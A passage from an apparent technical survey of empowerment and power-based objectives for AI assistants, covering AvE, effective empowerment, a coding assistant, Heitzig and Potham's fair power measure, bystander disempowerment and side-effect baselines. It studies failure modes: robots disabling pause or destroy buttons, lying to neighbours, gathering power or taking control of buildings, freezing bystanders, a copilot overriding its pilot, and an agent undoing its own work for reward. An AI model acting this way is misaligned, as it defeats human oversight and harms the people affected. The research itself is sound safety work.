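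Adversarial power does measure the power behind G's threat. If W wants room 3, it gets 0.7 after paying the toll and would get −0.3 if G took the money and shut the gate anyway, so G's power over W is 1. But G's power is also 1 if G opens the gate for free, since W's reward could then fall from 1 to 0. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing W's 0.7 with the 1 it would have had without the threat, which again requires a baseline.

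Harsanyi's strength of power doesn't fully separate rewards from penalties either. Baldwin points out that refusing costs B $100 whether A has promised a $100 reward or threatened a $100 penalty.

Records of what agents do are even less reliable here. A successful threat requires no further action, so it is harder to observe than a successful promise, which ends in a visible reward. Baldwin argues that observers therefore underestimate the role of threats in orderly societies, where most people comply, and overestimate it in international politics, where threats fail more often and the punishments are visible. An observer who measured G's power by how often it shut the gate would rate it lowest when everyone paid the toll.

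## Objectives that train an assistant to increase human power

A measure of power can also serve as a training objective. Li and Dennis used one to penalize each agent for the power others had over it. Training could instead reward an assistant for how much control a person has over what happens next, whatever the person's goals.

More usually, the assistant infers the person's goal and helps with it, which works as long as the inference is right. If G believes that W wants room 2, it has no reason to prefer Open to Half, even though Half shuts W out of room 3. A G that earns reward for W's empowerment chooses Open without having to guess W's goal.

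*AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment" (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers B and opens only B. A robot that aimed to increase the person's empowerment would open both B and C. Opening the other two wouldn't increase it further, because door A is too small for the person and door D leads to the same place as C. Du and colleagues also wanted the person to stay in charge. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can clear a path or carry the person to the other end, but only clearing a path leaves the person free to go somewhere else.

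### Assistance via Empowerment

The assistant's reward has two parts:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the human. The original reward covers anything that doesn't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ weights the person's empowerment. On a small grid, the program can estimate empowerment by sampling 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the log of the number of distinct end states. In a continuous world almost every end state is different, so counting them is useless, and the better methods were too slow for an assistant that learns while a person plays. Du and colleagues therefore used a faster proxy, the variance of the end states across a few simulated random futures.

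The variance proxy can rank situations wrongly. Someone who can reach only the two ends of a 10-metre corridor has 1 bit of empowerment, and the variance of the end points is 25. Someone who can stop at any of ten points a metre apart has 3.32 bits, but the variance is 8.25. Random gusts of wind would also raise the variance without giving anyone more control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise is small and the same everywhere.

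They first tested the idea on a grid in which heavy blocks trap a simulated person, who heads straight for a goal whenever the way is clear. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the goal. The table gives the success rate over 100 trials and the average number of steps in the successful ones.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
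| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from all spaces on the grid | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Maximises the proxy | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, so the assistant learned nothing new and neither of them moved again. The empowerment assistant avoided this problem but took longer, since it also cleared routes the person didn't need. Inferring the goal was clearly better when the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals.

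The second test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. A copilot saw the player's last 20 inputs but not the flags, and could override the player. Du and colleagues trained one copilot with the proxy as a bonus and one without. A simulated pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed in 30.7% of games with the bonus-trained copilot, 8.5% with the other copilot and 11.6% alone. The two copilots were about equally good for a pilot that tended to repeat its last action.

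Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus-trained copilot and in 17% with the other, and they agreed more strongly that the bonus-trained copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control over the craft higher with it, at 4.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions (p = 0.175). Their comments suggest that the bonus-trained copilot kept the craft steadier but limited their use of the side thrusters.

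The player and the copilot fly the same craft, and the bonus is calculated from simulated futures that start from that craft, whoever is steering. The bonus therefore rewards keeping the craft easy to steer but does not measure how much of the steering the player does. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a hovering craft can still reach many places that it could no longer reach after landing.

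### Learning empowerment from what people do

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced random simulated futures with a person's actual behaviour. Their assistant maximises effective empowerment, the mutual information between the person's actions and later states under the policies that the person and the assistant really follow:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

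Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the robot, $a^H_t$ is the human's action at step $t$, and $s^+$ is the state a random number of steps later, with smaller numbers more likely. An assistant can estimate the quantity from experience because it doesn't involve a maximum over hypothetical ways of acting.

The estimate uses successor representations, which are lists of numbers that encode where a situation tends to lead. One neural network produces such a list from the current state and both agents' actions, and another produces one from a possible future state. Training makes the two lists match when that future really followed and makes them differ when the future came from elsewhere in the data. A third network does the same job as the first without seeing the person's action. The difference between the two matches is, apart from a constant,

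$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}$$

and the assistant earns this as its reward. Suppose G opens the gate and W heads for room 3. Anyone who saw W's action would expect W in room 3 for certain, while anyone who didn't would give it a chance of 1/4, so G earns log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After Half, G earns only 1 bit.

Those figures assume that W's wishes vary. If W wants room 3 every day, W's move after Open is entirely predictable and G earns 0 bits. After Half, W picks at random between rooms 1 and 2, and G earns 1 bit. G would choose Half, so W would never get into room 3. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the general point that maximising this kind of information conflicts with pursuing a goal, because it requires random choices, which an agent pursuing a goal avoids.

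Myers and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption when they connect empowerment to reward. They assume that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that people can eventually reach every state, and that people usually but not always choose the better action, with a parameter β for how reliably they do so. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

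where J is the person's average reward over all the possible goals and e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment thus guarantees a minimum average reward of (e/β)√ℰ. An average over goals gives no protection to a W who always wants room 3. The guaranteed minimum also falls towards zero as β grows, so the theorem promises least to those who are best at pursuing their goals.

The newer method worked much better than the variance proxy on harder tasks. On the grid with two blocks, the two performed about equally, though the newer method learned more slowly. With more blocks, the newer method did clearly better, and the proxy did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also ran tests in three Overcooked kitchens, using a program trained to imitate human players in place of the person. Higher scores are better.

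| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Variance proxy | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the simulated person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. This made the person's choice of pot have more effect.

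No real people took part in the experiments, and the method needs to observe the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a game. Myers and colleagues also name a more basic problem. A couple who have a child will have fewer options for their holidays, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having children. People often give up options on purpose. The researchers also assume the assistant is helping only one person, and they warn that someone could flip the sign of the objective and use it to handicap political opponents.

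### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. These assistants often write a long block that starts well but then solves the wrong problem, and the programmer has to find and fix the part that went wrong. The goal was an assistant that writes the obvious parts and stops where the programmer has a decision to make.

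The Empower method cuts a finished program at a random point and trains the assistant to continue it, for longer when the next stretch is more predictable. A language model estimates the probability of the text that actually came next, and the training example ends just before that probability falls below 2^−η, where the designer chooses η.

Suppose the next three words of code have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and the fourth has a probability of 0.5 because the programmer is as likely to write something else. The first three words have a combined probability of 0.94, and all four have 0.47. With η = 0.32, the threshold is 0.80, so the example ends after three words and the programmer chooses the fourth.

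The method is linked to empowerment by an inequality. The mutual information between someone's next word and the future text cannot be larger than the uncertainty about that word, so a programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write a predictable word. But a word that is hard to predict may also have little influence. A variable's name, for example, can be very hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does, so the method may stop at choices that don't matter. It also never estimates what the programmer can do afterwards.

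Ellis and colleagues trained on 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution by the language model Gemma. They then let Gemma play the programmer on 554 new problems, accepting or rejecting suggestions and adding its own code. Empower raised Gemma's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on the same data without the stopping rule. Training on Gemma's code should make Gemma easy to predict, but Empower also had the highest success rate when a different model, Llama, played the programmer.

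Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained version of the same assistant that could suggest at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

| | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
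| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower's acceptance rate was higher because it made fewer suggestions. People accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained assistant. Empower interrupted them less and left them less to clean up. It is harder to tell whether it left them more control, partly because the study used η = 4, which lowers the threshold to about 0.06. In the example above, training text could then run through three even choices before stopping at a fourth. Participants had preferred this setting in a pilot study, although it lets the assistant make more of the decisions than the theory suggests it should.

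User preference is also a doubtful test of empowerment. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, warns that training for users' short-term satisfaction may favour behaviour that undermines their long-term empowerment. For example, users could enjoy a 15-minute session with a coding assistant even if a year of using it would leave them less able to program.

Later work has looked for better ways to estimate empowerment. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates it from recorded data, using whole skills instead of single actions, but its aim is to make an agent explore, not to help a person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with an alternative measure based on what people might want.

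### Counting the goals a person can reach

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed that alternative in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They consider a robot that helps a group of people without forming beliefs about what each person currently wants. The robot has a list of goals each person might have and a model of how the person would pursue each goal. A goal is a set of states in which the person's wish has come true.

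The lowest layer of the measure is the person's capability to attain one goal. For person h, goal g and state s,

$$C_h^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ is already true in } s \\ 0 & \text{if the game has ended without } g \\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where s′ is the next state and $\gamma_h$, just below 1, discounts goals that take longer to reach. Capability is therefore roughly the probability that h would succeed by trying. The robot's model of h can include mistakes, habits, social norms and false beliefs, all of which ordinary empowerment leaves out.

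Individual power combines the capabilities:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, so without discounting W has 2, 1 and 0 bits after Open, Half and Shut, as with empowerment. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from several conditions. For example, the names of the goals must not matter, unreachable goals must add nothing, and a person's total power in two unconnected games must be the sum of their power in each. Another condition, a preference for reliable success, requires ζ to be greater than 1. With ζ = 2, which they suggest, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes in all gives a capability of 1/2 for each outcome and is worth log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

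This preference would lead a robot using this measure to replace a lottery over the four rooms with a fixed assignment, even though W has no say in either case and gets the room it wants a quarter of the time in both. Under the lottery, W has a capability of 1/4 for each room and an individual power of log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits. If someone always sends W to room 1, W's individual power is 0 bits.

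The measure also depends on the list of goals. Dividing room 1 into 97 marked spots makes shutting the gate look almost harmless, as it did with POWER. If W can walk to any spot in a room it can enter, W has log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits after Open and log₂ 97 = 6.60 bits after Shut. Heitzig and Potham recognise that finely divided goals can distort the measure, and suggest deriving the goals from the states of the model. That would remove the choice of goals, but someone would still have to decide how finely to divide the states.

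Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how much the new measure differs from empowerment. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, and ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with individual power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. The environments made agreement more likely because every outcome was a goal someone might have, so they could not contain the useless switches that misled an empowerment-maximising robot earlier.

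### Sharing power between people

The next layer combines everyone's individual power into one number:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The parameter ξ sets how much extra weight the measure gives to people with little power. If ξ = 1 and two people have 2 bits each, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and P is 1. If one has 4 bits and the other 0, the sum is 1/16 + 1 = 1.0625, and P is about −0.09. Simply adding their bits would give 4 in both cases. As long as the second person has 0 bits, increasing the first person's power without limit only brings P closer to 0, which is the value of P when both people have 1 bit.

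*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the proposal, uses ξ = 1 for this reason. With this value, a robot cannot justify taking one person's last yes-or-no choice by giving more power to one other person who already has at least 1 bit, however large the gain. Gains to two other people can be enough to outweigh the loss. With three people at 1 bit each, P is −0.58. If the robot takes one person's only bit and raises the other two to 3 bits, P rises to −0.32. The 2026 version proves that no gain for k others, each starting with 1 bit, can make up for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against the interests of a thousand others therefore requires a ξ of about 10.

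Two further layers combine P over time and over uncertain futures, with penalties for uneven power and for risk. The robot then favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham chose this soft maximisation because their measure surely misses some aspects of power, and a robot that always maximised the score could push those aspects to an extreme.

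### How many options to offer

The main practical difference from empowerment is that the robot takes human error into account. Suppose it can offer a person k options, each fulfilling a different goal, and the person tends to choose the right one but sometimes slips. With a rationality of β, the chance of choosing the intended option is $e^\beta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$. Longer menus cover more goals but cause more mistakes. Individual power is highest when

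$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this gives $e^3 - 1$, or about 19 options.

| Options offered | Chance of choosing the intended one | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

A robot that counted options without allowing for mistakes would make the menu as long as possible. But even the menu the measure rates best leads the person to choose wrongly 47% of the time. With ζ = 2, the error rate at the best menu size is close to one half for anyone who is reasonably rational, because the robot gives better choosers longer menus. That error rate might be acceptable for picking a film but not a medicine. A larger ζ shortens the menu, and at ζ = 10 the person would choose correctly about 90% of the time.

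Mistakes also give the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. In one example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, makes a mistake 10% of the time, and loses 1% of the value for each step of delay. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability is 0.89. If it asks for one confirmation, and starts again whenever the answers disagree, capability rises to 0.96. Asking for a second confirmation lowers it slightly because of the added delay.

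The only experiment so far is small. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham put a robot and a simulated person on a grid with a key and a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce a sensible plan with one person and a few grid cells. Predictions about larger settings come from simplified models or informal argument.

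### Side effects

Heitzig and Potham model a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. A working button gives the person more power because it gives them another option. But the person loses the robot's help while it is paused, and loses it permanently if they destroy it. They predict that for most settings, the robot will protect itself by disabling the destroy button but will leave the pause button working.

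The robot may also disable the pause button. In a numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the pause button adds 1 bit. The robot leaves the button working only if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one step in eleven. A more useful robot is harder to stop: if its help were worth 100 bits, it would tolerate pauses in only about one step in a hundred. The robot disables the button because people are better off according to its score, so nothing within the objective would correct it if it misjudged its own usefulness.

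The robot might also mislead people about one another. Suppose two neighbours would each help to build a bridge only if they expected the other to help. The robot could get the bridge built, and so increase what both can do, by falsely telling each that the other had already agreed. Capability measures whether people would succeed, so a false belief that helps them succeed increases it. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any difference between what people expect each other to do and what the robot predicts they will do. This would discourage the lie to the neighbours, but other kinds of lie would need their own penalties.

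The robot may also gain more power than the people it serves. If it does research to help them and publishes everything it finds, some findings may be useful only to the robot because nobody else can understand them. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people's power also grows.

### The assistant's own power

If the robot's own power is a problem, the formulas offer no protection, because P is calculated only from people's power. Two situations in which people can attain the same goals equally well get the same score, however much the robot can do in each. Suppose G always plays Open and could take the gate off its hinges for good. W has 2 bits with or without the gate, so the objective gives G no reason to remove it. If taking control of every building in town would give W another 0.01 bits, the takeover would score higher, provided that G planned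 to keep all the doors open. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would seek power in general. Rewarding only human empowerment removes that direct incentive, but it does not stop the assistant from gathering power as a means to help.

This is because the robot calculates people's capabilities using its own intended policy. By Oberman's standard of what W can guarantee, W has 0 bits until the gate is removed and 2 bits afterwards. Heitzig and Potham prove that if a person is unsure what the robot will do, the robot can raise its score by making a binding commitment, because the person can then plan around it. But the best commitment is to the policy the robot would have followed anyway. In the gatekeeper example, W sees the gate before choosing a room, so a commitment adds nothing.

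Another of their suggestions, which goes further, is to reduce people's dependence on the robot by making it plan as if it might one day start working against them. If G has to assume a 1% chance that it will shut the gate out of malice, W's capability falls to 0.99 for each of rooms 2, 3 and 4, and W's power falls to 1.98 bits. This gives G a reason to remove the gate, but a benefit of just 0.03 bits from keeping it would outweigh that reason. A designer who wants a firm limit on the robot's power has to measure that power separately and add the limit to the objective.

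The aggregate also misses one person's power over another, for a similar reason. Suppose G is gone and another person, V, controls the gate. V has four rooms of their own, and nothing in the robot's model gives V a reason to shut W out. V and W each have 2 bits, so with ξ = 1 the aggregate is 1, the same as it would be without the gate. The aversion to inequality makes no difference, because V and W have equal power to reach their goals and differ only in the power V has over W. Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's ability to influence one another's capabilities and power. They leave it to future work that combines game theory with evidence about how people behave.

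## When helping one person reduces another's control

Most of the assistants in the previous section serve one person, and their objectives leave out everyone else. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how this affects a bystander. They added a second person to grids much like those of Du and colleagues, and trained assistants to expand only the user's options. The bystander regularly ended up with less control. A revised version with Zhang as an additional author, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds a formal definition of this loss of control and a larger sample of grids.

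### Definition and theorem

Bystander disempowerment is the fall in a bystander's effective empowerment under an assistant's policy, compared with a reference policy:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A), \qquad J_B(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathcal{E}_B(s_t;\pi)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the assistant's policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\mathcal{E}_B(s_t;\pi)$ is the bystander's effective empowerment at step $t$. The user and the bystander follow the same policies in both terms, so only the assistant's behaviour differs. This rules out cases like the two walled gardens.

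The theorem relates the effects of single choices to the bystander's total loss. Suppose that in some situations the assistant has an action that raises the user's empowerment by at least a certain amount and lowers the bystander's by at least 0.5 bits, compared with what the reference policy would do. If the assistant takes such an action 40% of the time and the reference policy only 10%, then over ten of these situations the assistant takes three more such actions. Ignoring discounting, the bystander loses at least 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 bits, minus any empowerment the assistant's other choices restore.

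This result follows almost directly from the assumption that each action reduces the bystander's control. An evaluator can still use it to look for choices that help the user but reduce the bystander's control, and that the assistant makes more often than the reference policy would. Finding these choices requires a model of the future, because the reduction from each choice includes the effects of everything that follows from it.

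### What the assistants learned to do

In the grids, each person earns a reward for reaching their own goal, whatever happens to the other. Nothing in the rewards sets the two against each other. The original study used four kinds of assistant:

- a robot that can push boxes next to it
- a robot that can also pull them
- an assistant without a body that can move any box on the grid
- an assistant without a body that can also freeze the bystander for four steps

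Yang and colleagues trained each kind of assistant with four objectives, none of which requires knowing anyone's goal. The objectives were the user's empowerment, the variance proxy from *AvE*, the number of states the user could reach, and how evenly the user's random moves would spread over those states. The researchers hand-designed one example grid for each kind, and the bystander lost a significant amount of empowerment in all four grids under every objective.

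In the first example, boxes hem in the user, and the bystander has to leave through a narrow hallway. The robot that can push and pull frees the user by shoving a box into the hallway, which shuts the bystander in. It could help the user just as much by stepping aside, and it could pull the box back afterwards. It does neither because its objective does not depend on where the bystander can go.

Weaker assistants were not safer. The robot that could only push boxes helped the user less than stronger assistants did but harmed the bystander about as much, and it could not undo a bad push. The assistant with the freeze button used it more as training went on, although no part of the objective rewarded freezing anyone. As its use increased, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell.

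To check whether the result depended on the two people's goals, the researchers made 110 versions of the hallway grid that differed only in the positions of the goals and a key. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, and the robot could not push the box there. So the loss came more from the shape of the grid than from the two people's goals. But the researchers acknowledge that this result is to be expected in a grid with a hallway that only one person can use at a time.

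The revised version therefore uses 400 random layouts on 5 × 5 grids, measures empowerment over three steps, and again compares four levels of ability. It also adds an assistant that knows the user's goal and tries to help the user reach it. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and ability. Among assistants that could freeze the bystander, the share varied across this whole range depending on the objective alone.

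The two objectives can easily conflict over whether to freeze a bystander. Freezing stops the bystander from walking into the user's way, but also from moving out of it. If the assistant knows the user's goal, blocking matters only along the user's route, whereas if it maximises the user's empowerment, blocking matters on every square the user could reach in the next three steps.

These percentages don't measure how often assistants would disempower bystanders in homes or hospitals. The program that generates the layouts starts the user on a square with few exits, blocks those exits with boxes, and then keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path. At the start, the user therefore has a lot of control to gain and the bystander has a lot to lose.

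What the experiments measure also differs slightly from the definition. To estimate a person's empowerment, the program tries each possible first move, lets everyone move at random after that, and calculates how much the first move reveals about where the person ends up. Suppose someone can step in four directions or stay put, and the program looks one step ahead. In the open, the five actions lead to five different squares, so the estimate is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a dead end with one way out, four of the five actions leave the person in place, and the estimate is 0.72 bits. If a box blocks the way out, the estimate is 0. The estimate depends on where the assistant has left people and boxes, but not on what the assistant is likely to do next.

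### Counting both people

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment, which Yang and colleagues call joint empowerment. They had expected it to fail, but they tested it on the 106 versions of the hallway grid in which the bystander had ended up worse off. The evidence for it therefore comes from variations on a single map, not from the 400 random layouts.

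The remedy worked fairly well for the bystander, whose empowerment rose in about half of the 106 layouts (52% according to the main text, but 51 layouts, or 48%, according to the appendix). In that half, the bystander's empowerment was 2.08% higher than with an assistant that acted at random. In the other half it was 0.59% lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The remedy therefore mostly returned bystanders' empowerment to about the level it would have had with a random assistant.

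Across the 106 layouts, the user's reward was significantly lower and the bystander's significantly higher when the assistant looked after both people than when it looked after the user alone. In the original hallway grid, both people were still better off than with a random assistant. The revised paper leaves open the moral question of whether the user should accept less help for the bystander's sake.

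Part of the loss may come from giving both people equal weight. In the hallway, the robot could have freed the user without hurting anyone, so it needed only a reason to choose between two equally helpful actions. Suppose stepping aside leaves each person with 2 bits, while pushing the box leaves the user with 2 and the bystander with 0. Any positive weight on the bystander favours stepping aside. If a third action would leave the user with 1.5 bits and the bystander with 2.6, equal weights favour that action, because its total is 4.1 bits and the total for stepping aside is 4. A weight of 0.1 on the bystander still favours stepping aside.

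*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) builds such weights, called caring coefficients, into an agent's reward, and each person can have a different one. The agent pursues only its own reward if everyone else's coefficient is zero, and works entirely for others if its own is zero. In another proposed version, the agent looks after whoever would end up worst off.

Another weakness of adding two people's bits is that the sum can rise while one of them loses everything. Suppose the user starts with 0 bits and the bystander with 2, and the assistant can leave the user with 3 and the bystander with 0. The sum rises from 2 to 3. The inequality-averse measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also rises, from −0.32 to −0.17 with ξ = 1, because it treats people as interchangeable, and the lower of the two values is still 0 while the higher has gone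 from 2 to 3. Neither measure accounts for the assistant taking away the bystander's 2 bits.

The name "joint empowerment" can also mislead. The researchers credit the idea to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), which uses the name for how much all the agents together can affect the next state, as if they were a single organism. That quantity can differ from the researchers' sum of individual figures. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end, and flipping either one changes the light. If each of two people treats the other as flipping at random, neither can control the light, and their individual figures add up to 0 bits. Together they can choose whether the light is on, which is 1 bit.

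### How much depends on the reference policy

In the gatekeeper example, W has 2 bits after Open, 1 after Half and 0 after Shut. The table gives the number of bits W loses, measured after G's move, under three reference policies. Negative numbers are gains.

| G's move | Compared with Open | Compared with a random move | Compared with Shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Half | 1 | 0 | −1 |
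| Shut | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If G picks its move at random, W has (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1 bit on average. Compared with that average, Half counts as no loss to W, even though it closes two rooms, and Open counts as a gain of 1 bit.

A random reference policy also depends on how many actions the modeller lists. If G can shut the gate with a bolt, a bar or a chain, and these count as separate actions, G has five moves and a random choice among them leaves W with 0.6 bits on average. Shutting the gate now appears to take 0.6 bits from W instead of 1, and Half appears to give W 0.4 bits. The more ways an assistant has of doing harm, the more harm its random counterpart does, and the smaller the measured loss. In the grids, a random assistant with a freeze button sometimes presses it, so a bystander who is never frozen looks slightly favoured.

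In their graphs, Yang and colleagues compare the trained assistant with a random one. When they sort the 110 layouts, however, they compare it with the same assistant before it had learned much. They count a bystander as disempowered if the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell between the first five rounds of training and the last five.

Formal theories of harm have the same gap. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines the harm an action does relative to a default action or policy, which the user must supply. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead uses a default level of wellbeing, and an outcome can count as harm only if it falls below that level. If W's default is 1 bit, only Shut can harm W. Using a default level removes the need to say what G would otherwise have done, but someone still has to say how much W is due.

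### Doing nothing as the reference

Research on side effects has a longer history of choosing reference policies. Its usual example is a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room because nobody told it not to. The solution is to penalize the robot for leaving the world different from some baseline, most commonly what would have happened if it had done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three versions of the baseline, each with a drawback.

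The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the robot started. In one test grid, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Once the customer has eaten it, the world can never return to its starting state, so the penalty gives the robot a reason to take the sushi away. If G had to preserve W's starting options, it would similarly have a reason to stop W from locking a room W no longer wants.

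Another baseline is the state the world would now be in if the robot had never acted. With this baseline, the robot can leave the sushi alone, but it may undo its own work. When its job was to save a vase from falling off the end of a belt, it took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have if the robot had done nothing. A G whose job is to let W in could open the gate, collect its reward, and shut the gate before W got there.

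The last version compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so putting the vase back now brings a penalty. But once the gate is shut, doing nothing leaves it shut, so keeping W out for another day brings no further penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give an example in which a robot has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward, so it has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with inaction from the beginning. That would keep G's reading at 2 bits for as long as the gate stayed shut, if the gate would have stood open without G. But for an assistant that has been part of a household for years, this comparison requires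 working out what those years would have been like without the assistant.

Doing nothing isn't always harmless, either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing soon crashes. A self-driving car with inaction as its baseline would therefore receive no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone who knows what driving is for has to specify it. They leave the choice of baseline open in the later paper too, stressing that it should represent what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor good.

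Even an imperfect baseline can change behaviour a great deal. In the 2020 experiments, an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible took the sushi in every episode. It never took the sushi when the researchers limited the reward to tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had done nothing. Joint empowerment has no such limit, so an assistant that maximises it has a reason to hold the door open when a bystander wants to shut themselves in to work.

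### Counting rooms instead of bits

Side-effect measures also differ from bystander disempowerment in what they count. Relative reachability, the measure in the 2018 paper, is the average drop in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with the baseline. A state that becomes easier to reach counts as zero. For W's four rooms, with Open as the baseline, relative reachability is 1/2 for Half and 3/4 for Shut.

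If G moves at random, W can always reach room 1, can reach room 2 two thirds of the time, and can reach rooms 3 and 4 a third of the time each. Against this baseline, Half causes W no loss in bits, but relative reachability gives a loss of (1/3 + 1/3)/4 = 1/6, because guaranteed access to room 2 does not make up for losing rooms 3 and 4. Open gives 0, so it no longer counts as a benefit to W. Krakovna and colleagues describe an even clearer difference. If G replaces rooms 1 and 2 with rooms 3 and 4, W's empowerment is 1 bit before and after, so a measure based on the fall in empowerment does not detect the change, while relative reachability gives 1/2.

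Unlike measures that ignore improvements, attainable utility preservation, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on, penalises both improvements and losses in how well an agent could pursue a set of goals. This helps to stop an agent from gathering abilities it doesn't need, but it would be a perverse way to protect W. If the baseline is Half and the goals are the four rooms, opening the gate changes W's access to two rooms and shutting it changes W's access to one, so G's penalty would be twice as large for opening it.

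Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that these measures were meant for an agent's own abilities. If G can reopen the gate whenever it likes, shutting it removes none of G's options, so the penalty is zero even while W stands outside. They propose measuring the effect on other agents' expected future rewards instead. One version does not reward the agent for leaving others better off than they were at the start. If the gate starts at Half, a W who gets in half the time contributes 1/2 to G's reward after Open or Half and 1/4 after Shut. G then has a reason not to shut the gate but no reason to open it. This version fits an assistant whose only duty to a bystander is to leave them no worse off.

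### A bystander who never adapts

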